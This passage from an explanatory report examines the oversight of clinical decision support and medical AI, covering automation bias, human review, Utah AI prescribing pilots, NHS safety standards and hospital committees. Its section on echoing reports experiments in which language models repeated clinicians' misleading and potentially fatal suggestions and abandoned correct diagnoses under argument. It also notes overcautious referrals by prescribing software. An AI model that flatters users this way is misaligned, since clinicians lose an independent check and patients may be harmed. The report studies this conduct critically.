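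Outcome data become harder to trust once clinicians can see the model's scores. The study at four health systems, like most studies, counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. An alert can also make the model look less accurate if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, because the patient then never meets the definition and the alert counts as false.

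Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is reassuring, but they note that drift from changes in clinicians' behavior has no standard solution. Their data also came from the period immediately after each launch, so they can't show how the model's performance changes over time. Running a model silently, as the Boston hospitals did, avoids drift from clinicians' behavior only until the hospital starts to use the model.

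A fault found in one place may remain unfixed elsewhere. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that 95 organizations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Complaints, luck and routine checks

In the cases where the discoverer is known, informaticians were seldom the first to notice a fault, although their advocates claim that they catch them. Nurses and doctors complained about the surges at the Brigham and the sepsis alerts at Michigan. The amiodarone fault was found by chance. Researchers on special projects found the gap in lead reminders and measured the sepsis model's accuracy. The clearest success for routine surveillance is the scan-ordering service, where an automatic check took four days to detect a failure that no one had complained about.

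The Brigham's experience suggests that hiring informaticians is not enough. It had advanced tools for managing its rules and a dedicated team to look after them, but nobody had the job of watching the counts, and it missed the amiodarone fault for more than three years.

The published cases understate what informaticians catch. Many of the problems described in the 2018 interviews had come up in testing, before the rule went live, and the researchers left most of those out of their collection. Informaticians also did much of the work after someone noticed a fault. Work on the isolation alert required people who could read its logic and people who knew why the nurses ignored it, and the team at Mayo brought them together. Mayo's decision support committee has since begun using dashboards to help track alerts over time.

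So the claim holds better for explaining faults than for noticing them. To notice faults, a hospital needs complaints to reach the right people, and automatic checks for failures that nobody can see. An informatician is well placed to set up those checks, which require deciding which alerts matter most, how many to expect, and whether a sudden drop is due to a fault or the end of flu season.

Counting a tool's outputs is much less useful for monitoring the language models that now draft letters and visit notes. Such a model produces a note for every visit, so the count stays the same when the quality of the notes falls. A hospital could test the model on a fixed set of recorded visits whenever the vendor updates it, much as it would retest old rules after an upgrade. It could also measure how much clinicians change the drafts before signing them, but fewer edits could mean either that the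 drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely.

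## What clinicians catch when they review AI output

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted visit note without changing a word may have read it closely or not at all. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, and the hospital can say it has a "human in the loop". The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to *Clinician in the loop*, a critical essay in the BMJ (Toro-Tobon, 2026).

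People use the phrase for two arrangements, and a hospital can have either without the other. In the first, a clinician checks each output. In the second, people with the right expertise decide what the system should do, where it runs, how its output looks and when to change it, and the clinician at the bedside uses the resulting system.

### Four loops

AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, from 2026, call the human in the loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and split the idea into four loops:

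| Loop | What people decide in it | What an informatician does there |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the tool should do, with advice from clinicians and patients | Elicits knowledge, writes the specification, tests drafts on real cases |
| Clinical | Who prompts the tool, who reads the output, how it appears, and whether to accept, modify or override it | Sets the display and timing, and reads the output too when seeing patients |
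| Governance | Which tools to deploy, where, on what evidence and with what trade-offs | Advises the committee and sometimes votes |
| Learning | Who monitors performance, detects drift, manages updates and answers for changes | Watches counts, comments and outcomes, and explains faults |

AMIA doesn't assign the loops to any profession, so the last column is inferred from the work informaticians do. Bedside review is only part of the clinical loop. During the pandemic, a nurse at Michigan could dismiss individual sepsis alerts, but pausing the alerts was a decision for the governance loop.

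AMIA concludes that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because a clinician has limited information in any one interaction. The association has an interest in this conclusion, since it represents informaticians, who would do much of the work in the other three loops. But the care-management score supports the conclusion, because no doctor could have found the score's bias by looking at one patient. AMIA also observes that people generally regard decision support as lower risk when a clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient, which is reasonable only if clinicians catch a good share of the errors.

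### Knowing the patient

The argument for bedside review depends on four premises:

1. The clinician knows the patient.
2. The clinician can see when the output is wrong.
3. The clinician has time to look.
4. The clinician is free to disagree.

If all four hold, few wrong outputs should reach patients. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, gives a similar list of conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The usual argument lists knowledge of the patient instead of knowledge of the system, but a reviewer needs both.

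Knowledge of the patient is the best reason to have a clinician review AI output. The doctor who overrode the warfarin warning was right because the patient had stopped taking the drug, which the record didn't show. However, many reviewers have never met the patient.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. During the pilot's opening phase, a physician reviews every renewal the software recommends. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy's dispensing history leaves out: recent laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, allergies, and notes from a specialist who may have stopped the drug.

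The memorandum adds that ordinary renewals aren't much better. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent results. The office therefore argues that it shouldn't hold the software to a standard that existing services fail to meet. The same practice is also a reason to doubt that a physician's signature on a renewal was ever much of a check. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) takes the opposite view, that each refill requires a clinical reassessment, though it is describing what a renewal should involve, while the memorandum is describing what often happens.

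Early results from a Utah pilot show how limited a review can be when the reviewer sees only what the software collected. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, based on the information the AI had gathered, and wanted more information for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

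State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. That is a fair test of judgment, but it can't reveal a fact that both the AI and the reviewers lacked. If the software had no record that a cardiologist had stopped a drug, the reviewer probably wouldn't know either, and the two would agree. The reviewers were also the company's own physicians and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out, and the state has started an independent review.

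Experts also found problems in the list of eligible drugs itself. Clinicians advising the state had several drugs removed before launch. After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. A physician reviewing a flecainide renewal can refuse that one request, but only someone working on the design can remove the drug from the list.

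### Seeing the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output over one's own judgment or other available evidence. Researchers were studying it in medicine long before language models existed.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each. The doctors answered each scenario, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their answer. They did better overall with the advice, switching from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1 percent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 percent.

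Later experiments found larger effects. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists classified correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
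|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy with good and bad suggestions and don't show how they would have done unaided.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays, with and without AI help. Without it, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased version favored a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever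 the patient was 80 or older.

The researchers also showed some clinicians which part of the X-ray had influenced the model. This should have exposed the bias, but accuracy with the biased model improved by only about two points, which could have been chance. AMIA's minimum requirements for oversight include a system that explains its output. The experiment suggests that an explanation may not help unless clinicians know what to look for in it.

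Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other half.

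All of these are experiments with written or stored cases, and most contained far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate. These differences could bias the results in either direction. Clinicians who see frequent errors may grow suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share when errors are rare. But a doctor with a real patient has more at stake and can ask another question, so might catch more.

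### Time and the freedom to disagree

Suppose a careful check of an AI-drafted letter takes three minutes and one letter in 50 contains a serious error. Even a clinician who catches every error spends an average of 150 minutes checking for each one found. If the vendor improves the model until only one letter in 500 has a serious error, that time rises to 25 hours. Patients are safer with the better model, but its errors are harder to catch because few people will keep reading closely for 25 hours without finding one. Frequent false alerts wear clinicians down in a similar way.

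Abulibdeh (2026) argues in the Lancet essay *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. Abulibdeh also points out that clinicians in many poorer countries see so many patients that a rule requiring constant human review is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

Even a clinician who has time and spots the error may have reasons to let it stand. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor is formally free to reject it, but only that choice brings extra work and legal risk. The doctor would have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify the lack of a biopsy, and may be liable for the delay if the nodule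 later proves to be cancer.

The critics draw different conclusions from problems like these. Toro-Tobon objects that relying on the clinician shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In the legal paper *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) argues for performance standards that account for how much clinicians and their circumstances vary. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to provide the conditions for good review at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it.

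Abulibdeh doubts that better conditions would be enough, because a single reviewer cannot see harm to particular groups of patients. The essay proposes community bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability for the organizations that build and deploy them.

### When the model has read the doctor's opinion

A review is most useful when the reviewer and the system under review make errors independently. Clinicians who share their thinking with a language model can lose that independence before the review begins.

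Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's opinion changes a model's. They took 61 Case Records, published accounts of difficult diagnoses in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and removed the doctors' discussion and the answer. They then asked 21 variants of eight language models for a ranked list of diagnoses and a list of next steps. Some variants differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each one worked through every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

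- It saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's opinion, which included the correct diagnosis and sensible next steps.
- It also saw a misleading opinion, which left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The models had instructions to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but their answers still moved toward the clinician's. After the models saw the expert's opinion, the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent.

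When given the expert's opinion, all 21 model variants included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from the models repeating the expert's list, since the correct diagnosis was on it. Lopez and colleagues couldn't separate this repetition from better reasoning.

The misleading opinion made the models include the correct diagnosis less often. The rate fell by 5.4 points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 variants. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for the version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that reasoned most did not fall. Clinicians judged that some of the misleading steps could cause a death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of these steps at least once in its 20 attempts, and the same version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1 percent.

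GPT-5 without extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5 percent of its answers on its own, but in 65.1 percent when given a misleading opinion. That drop makes the model less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor misses the diagnosis in 200 of 1,000 difficult cases, and those 200 are no harder than average for the model. The model would also miss about 49 of them on its own, and about 70 if given the doctor's opinion first. Its accuracy improves in the other 800 cases, but the doctor had already diagnosed those correctly.

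The doctor can't easily see this happening because, unlike open flattery, an echoed diagnosis looks like part of an independent analysis. A doctor who finds a familiar idea there will probably take it as confirmation. The problem could also arise without any conversation, because a model that summarizes a patient's chart reads the doctor's working diagnosis in the notes.

Arguing with the model is not a reliable test either. In another experiment, the researchers had a simulated clinician challenge each model's chosen diagnosis. If the model was wrong, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and if it was right, for a plausible wrong one. This is how often some of the models gave way:

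| Model | Wrong at first, accepted the correct diagnosis | Right at first, accepted the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When a model comes to agree with a doctor, dividing the middle column by the last gives a rough idea of how strongly that suggests the doctor is right. The ratio is 1.03 for GPT-4o, so its agreement is almost no evidence. For GPT-5 with reasoning it is around 4, which is useful evidence, but that model also rejected most valid corrections. The comparison is approximate because the two columns cover different cases.

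A medical student drafted the clinicians' opinions for these experiments and experienced clinicians reviewed them, so real opinions might have different effects. However, the researchers also gave GPT-4o diagnoses and plans that practicing clinicians had written in an earlier trial, and the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and some may be less swayed by clinicians' opinions. The study did not test whether a human reviewer would notice that a model was repeating those opinions.

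One simple remedy is for doctors to ask for the model's view before giving their own. Another is for the hospital to have its software add a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to whatever the doctor types. In GPT-5, the added sentence recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions and kept the benefit of good ones, but it didn't reliably stop the model from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

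Another remedy is to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Averaged across the models, this cut the rate at which they repeated potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent and kept 73.1 percent of the expert's helpful steps, but it costs about 20 times as much to run. Most doctors can't make such changes themselves, but an informatician who configures the tool can. The informatician can also use the hospital's own cases to compare the tool's answers with and without the doctor's opinion.

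### Friedman's theorem

If AI alone does better than a clinician who uses it, the case for review looks weaker still. In 2009 the informatician Charles Friedman proposed what he called a "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, which is a guiding claim with no mathematical proof. It holds that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it:

(person + computer) > person

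Friedman added that the outcome depends on how the person and the resource interact, which nobody can fully predict in advance.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an essay in BMJ Digital Health & AI, states Friedman's theorem in a stronger form, that human and computer together "will outperform either alone". It argues that recent studies contradict this, because AI systems have done better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to them. The results do contradict the stronger form, but Friedman's own version doesn't compare the pair with the computer alone.

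*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the best-known results. Fifty physicians worked through up to six cases each, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. These results give little support even to Friedman's own version of the claim, that a person does better with an information resource than without one.

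In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician and the AI analyzed each case separately before the AI compared their answers. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, though its lead over the two collaborating groups could have been due to chance. Friedman's version holds here, probably because of how the work was arranged. The trial also supplied the clinicians' opinions for the echo test, so some of the AI's agreement with clinicians when it later compared their answers may have been echoing.

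A weaker diagnostician can still be a useful reviewer, provided that the errors they correct outnumber the good answers they spoil. Suppose a clinician rejects 60 percent of an AI's wrong outputs and 5 percent of its right ones, and that every rejection of a right output leads to a wrong decision, while every rejection of a wrong one fixes it. The effect per 1,000 outputs depends on how often the AI is wrong:

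| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Right outputs the clinician spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |

Review by the same clinician reduces the total by 15 errors with the weaker AI but increases it by 37 with the better one, correcting 12 errors and introducing 49. This happens because real errors are rare in the better AI's output, just as true cases are rare with sepsis alerts. Review may still be worthwhile if the 12 corrected errors are dangerous and the 49 new ones are trivial. A hospital would usually do better to direct its clinicians to the outputs most likely to be wrong or to cause serious harm.

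The argument for keeping the clinician is stronger than scores on written cases suggest. Someone has to talk to the patient, examine them and choose which facts to write down before the AI can be given such a case. Lopez and colleagues cite research in which AI failed to help members of the public identify their conditions, although the same models did well on their own. A clinician knows what to ask and can notice what a patient leaves out. The essay in BMJ Digital Health & AI also acknowledges that the tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical work and that many participants had never used advanced AI, so their results might improve with practice.

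These are good reasons to have a clinician gather the facts and discuss the options with the patient, but weaker reasons to have one approve a finished answer.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96 percent of the software's recommendations.

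Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The published accounts agree on this outline but not on the details, including those in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company:

| Patients | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News, quoting Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves each prescription | Two physicians independently approve each prescription |
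| Up to 500 | Daily review after the software prescribes | Review of every case at least weekly, after the software prescribes |
| Later patients | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of a 10 percent sample, plus every escalation or side effect |

Nolla says it can move to the next stage only with 95 percent agreement from physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

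A physician who approves treatments in advance can stop one that doesn't suit the face in the photographs or conflicts with an answer on the questionnaire. A second physician helps if the first is careless. But neither can detect a fact that is missing from the questionnaire. For example, some acne creams contain retinoids, which doctors usually avoid in pregnancy, and a patient may not yet know she is pregnant. One hundred patients are also too few to rule out uncommon harms. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

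The agreement target also has a weakness. If physicians see the software's choice before making their own, automation bias will tend to raise agreement. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical advisor. Reviewers are less free to disagree when their company needs 95 percent agreement to proceed, though this doesn't show that anyone's judgment is biased. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does give Nolla a reason to look for problems, because it makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm that its software's outputs cause.

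Once physicians review prescriptions only afterward, they can no longer stop a patient from taking the first dose of a bad one. This matters less with a skin cream than with a blood thinner, since a physician can usually contact the patient before much harm is done. Reviewing several hundred cases can also reveal patterns, such as a treatment the software chooses too often for darker skin. Rare harms remain hard to find. If a serious reaction affects one patient in 1,000, there is only a 39 percent chance that at least one of 500 patients will have it. Nolla expects this stage to last at least eight weeks, but acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so some failures would appear only after the stage ended.

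Reviewing a sample is a good way to estimate how common a frequent problem is, but it can easily miss individual errors. Suppose five of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong. A random 10 percent sample has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them, and if the reviewer recognizes only half of the errors, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 23 percent. Reviewing every reported side effect would help if patients report them. If the software wrongly turns someone away, that person may leave and wouldn't appear in a sample of prescriptions.

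The state could test the reviewers as well as the software while physicians still approve every prescription. Some physicians could choose a treatment from the photographs and questionnaire before seeing the software's choice. An informatician could add fictional patients whose prescriptions contain known errors to the queue and count how many errors the physicians catch. If they caught six in ten, and correctly rejected five of every 100 real prescriptions, that would suggest the software had made about eight errors per 100 and about three had reached patients.

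## Who has the authority to change or stop a system

The physicians who check Nolla's acne prescriptions can refuse one that comes to them for approval, but only the company can change the software.

Authority over a system is the power to refuse it, alter it or switch it off. People who give an opinion on a system or take the blame when it fails may not have this authority. In 2015 a patient group objected to the liver score's five-year limit, but the developers kept it. An endocrinologist may be liable for rejecting an AI tool's warning about a thyroid nodule, but has no say in how the tool produces its warnings. The review board in Philadelphia, by contrast, had authority over the warfarin block and used that authority to end the trial.

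To understand an expert's authority to change or stop a system, it helps to know who appoints them, who pays them, what they may stop and what only the vendor can change. Their title reveals little about these things. England's rules centre on a named clinician, while American hospitals mostly rely on committees.

### England's Clinical Safety Officer

Two standards govern software safety in England's National Health Service (NHS). According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organizations that use them. Each company and each organization must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The role is a hybrid, but the officer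 need not be a trained informatician.

The standards produce a chain of documents. For software that drafts visit notes from a recording, it would run roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer plans how it will manage clinical risk and appoints its officer.
2. Its staff fill in a hazard log. This lists the ways the product could harm a patient, what might cause each one, how severe and how likely the harm is, and which controls reduce it.
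3. They write a clinical safety case report, which argues from evidence that the product is safe enough, and the officer signs it off.
4. The manufacturer tells the hospital which controls it is leaving to the hospital, as NHS guidance requires.
5. The hospital's own officer oversees a second hazard log and safety case, this time for the hospital's clinics, staff and connected systems.
6. The hospital records a decision about how much remaining risk it will accept on its patients' behalf.
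7. Staff update the documents after incidents and upgrades, and again when the hospital retires the software.

The safety case began in the nuclear industry. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts it with approaches that treat a product as safe once it meets certain technical standards. A safety case has to show that the relevant risks have been understood and dealt with, so a reader can dispute the argument as well as the evidence.

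One entry in the two hazard logs might look like this:

| | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft gives the wrong dose of a drug | The same |
| Cause | The software mishears a number | Two clinics are noisy, and some patients use interpreters |
| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes that dose | The same; family doctors rely on these letters |
| Control | The software highlights every dose | Staff compare 50 notes a month with the recordings |
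| Control left to the hospital | A doctor checks the draft before signing | Doctors get time to check, and the hospital tests whether they do |
| Remaining risk | Low | Medium until the first tests are in |

The manufacturer's "low" risk rating is justified only if a doctor reads the draft closely, and experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that this will happen. A hospital officer who doesn't know that research may copy the rating instead of refusing to accept it until someone has deliberately put a few wrong doses into drafts and counted how many the doctors catch.

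The definition of a health IT system is broad enough to cover AI because it includes any product that provides electronic information for health or social care. This matters most for tools that other rules don't cover. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, does not treat some tools that only transcribe or summarize consultations as medical devices. The safety case may be the main formal check on such a tool before it reaches patients.

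The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI. A safety case covers one version of a product in one setting. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model every few months, the hospital's officer has to find out about each change and judge whether the safety case still holds, often without seeing how the new model differs.

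A hospital that follows DCB0160 doesn't launch a product without a safety case, so the clinical safety officer can delay a launch by refusing to sign it. But the hospital appoints and pays the officer, and its senior managers make the final decision. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, from the consultancy Safehand, stresses that those managers are always accountable, and never the officer personally. Some suppliers also face an outside check. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an assurance process in which the health service's own clinical safety group, which neither the supplier nor the hospital employs, examines a supplier's documents before issuing a "Clinical Authority to Release".

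### Ten thousand tools without a safety case

Nobody knew how many organizations followed the standards until *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 deployments of digital tools between them, counting a product once for each organization that used it. Where organizations supplied enough data, 17.3 percent of deployments had safety cases under both standards and 70.1 percent had none. If the same share applies to all the deployments, more than 10,000 have no safety case on record.

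These figures measure paperwork, and an organization may have assessed a product but lost the documents. They also count a hospital's main record system the same as a minor tool. Having a safety case proves little, because Oskrochi and colleagues know of some that staff copied from a template or another hospital. Some trusts reported only three tools and others more than a thousand, so they were clearly using different definitions.

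The silent failures at the Brigham and a case that Oskrochi and colleagues cite cast doubt on a council of safety officers' argument that systems which have run for years without trouble probably pose less risk. In the case they cite, which involved QRISK2, a calculator that estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke, an error in matching medical codes went uncorrected in one supplier's software for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

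Thirteen organizations reported safety cases for every tool they used, including one organization with 50, so compliance is feasible at a moderate scale. Most hospitals probably don't give officers the means to achieve it. Officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it in online modules, whereas an American informatics fellowship lasts at least 24 months. Oskrochi and colleagues argue that officers also need the confidence to challenge senior managers and the kind of independence that data protection officers have. Data protection law forbids an organization to dismiss or penalize its data protection officer for doing the job.

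Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the safety standards, according to NHS England, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement. Amendments in force since July 2025 changed this duty to "must comply", and others in force since February 2026 allow it to cover IT suppliers. These changes will probably apply only once NHS England revises the standards.

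That revision is under way. In a consultation that closed on September 11, 2026, NHS England asked whether to keep the Clinical Safety Officer role, whether experienced people without a clinical registration should qualify for it, and whether guidance should extend to AI. It also listed protected time as one kind of support officers might need. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), who works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, wants to keep the standards but objects that organizations have reduced them to paperwork for satisfying procurement staff. Flashman also argues that officers have never had the time, authority or protection their role requires.

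A separate national commission on AI in health care has recommended that contracts state which risk controls the manufacturer and the provider must each maintain, so that frontline staff don't bear the "full weight" of responsibility after a product's launch. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Such contracts could considerably strengthen the position of a hospital's officer, who could point to a clause when a vendor changes a model without warning.

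### Committees in American hospitals

American law doesn't require hospitals to appoint anyone like the Clinical Safety Officer. Michigan Medicine, a large academic health system, divides the work among the members of a committee. Its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives votes to nine departments or units, four of which represent informatics (physician, nursing, pathology and radiology). The others include ethics, information technology and the chief medical office. Patients have no vote, though the office of patient experience can attend as a guest.

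Someone who wants to introduce an AI tool first meets the committee's chairs, who check that the need is real, that suitable data exist and that the hospital doesn't already own something similar. The committee can then have the tool built and run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should see its output. At least six of the nine units must attend a vote, and all voting members present must agree to endorse a tool, so any one of those units can hold it up.

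This is substantial power over new tools, but it has gaps. Under the charter, sponsors "should" seek endorsement, and a different committee decides on funding. The charter also gives the committee no explicit power to withdraw an endorsement or switch off a tool already in use. Someone at Michigan evidently had such power in April 2020, when the hospital paused its sepsis alerts, but a nurse reading the charter today couldn't tell whom to call. If removing a tool required a unanimous vote, as endorsement does, one member could keep a doubtful tool in use.

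*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of checkpoints at Duke University's health system where reviewers can halt a model during development and deployment. The process covered 52 models when Duke's staff published their account of it.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. Hussein and colleagues summarize its main themes as risk-based management, multidisciplinary governance teams, broad accountability and continuous monitoring. The Joint Commission planned to follow the guidance with a voluntary certification. Certification could help informaticians argue for staff, but its value depends on what the inspectors check. They can easily confirm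 that a committee exists and keeps minutes. They would learn more by asking which tool the committee last refused or switched off, and how long that took.

There isn't much evidence that committees work. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 proposed frameworks, all of which stressed the role of multidisciplinary bodies. Only six came from primary studies, and 17 scored three or less out of seven for information on how to implement them. The frameworks may agree partly because their authors read one another's work.

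Surveys show that some hospitals using predictive models don't do the testing that a committee would need. Hussein and colleagues cite findings that most American hospitals use predictive models, but that only two thirds assess them for accuracy and half for bias. The figures are higher in the more recent *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal data brief from September 2025, which reports that 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024 and 74 percent for bias. Hospitals reported this themselves, so the figures don't show how thorough the tests were. For example, a hospital that checked its sepsis model against billing codes could truthfully report that it had evaluated the model for accuracy.

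Smaller hospitals have the most trouble. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks mostly assume a hospital has the staff of a large academic health system, including data scientists, statisticians and specialists in putting research into practice. Michigan's charter names 23 core members and leaders, six of whom are associate chief medical information officers. A rural hospital with one part-time informatician can't copy that, but it could ask its vendor for results from similar hospitals or share a committee with neighboring hospitals.

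### An alert with a sponsor

The arrangements in England and Michigan rely on the experts wanting to protect patients. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied electronic health records, is an example of what can happen when someone else pays for the specification.

Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The two signed a contract on March 1, 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. Prosecutors state in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* that the opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion told the opioid maker to expect a good return because doctors would prescribe more extended-release opioids.

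Prosecutors called the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

The pain alert was one of 14 such arrangements. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for which patients would trigger them, and sometimes drafted the text that doctors read. Clinical informaticians make the same decisions when they turn a guideline into a rule. The alerts didn't always match accepted medical standards, but the software presumably worked as written, so counting alerts or testing the software on fictional patients would not have revealed the problem.

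The Department of Justice describes the marketers' part in designing the alert but names no physician or informatician who wrote, approved or opposed it. The case therefore can't show whether a clinician with authority would have stopped it. The department also doesn't credit a doctor's complaint with exposing the scheme. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, reported in securities filings that federal prosecutors in Vermont had demanded documents from Practice Fusion in March 2017. Doctors who saw the alert could override it for one patient after another without learning that an opioid maker had paid for it.

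In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. About $118.6 million settled civil claims, and the rest was a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the forfeited payment. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that this was the first criminal case against a supplier of electronic health records. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct and hire an independent oversight organization, which must approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it.

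That organization could refuse an alert outright, an authority that many informaticians lack. The company still paid for the organization, but prosecutors could enforce the agreement. The organization's authority covered only sponsored alerts and not, for example, an ordinary alert that the company had designed badly.

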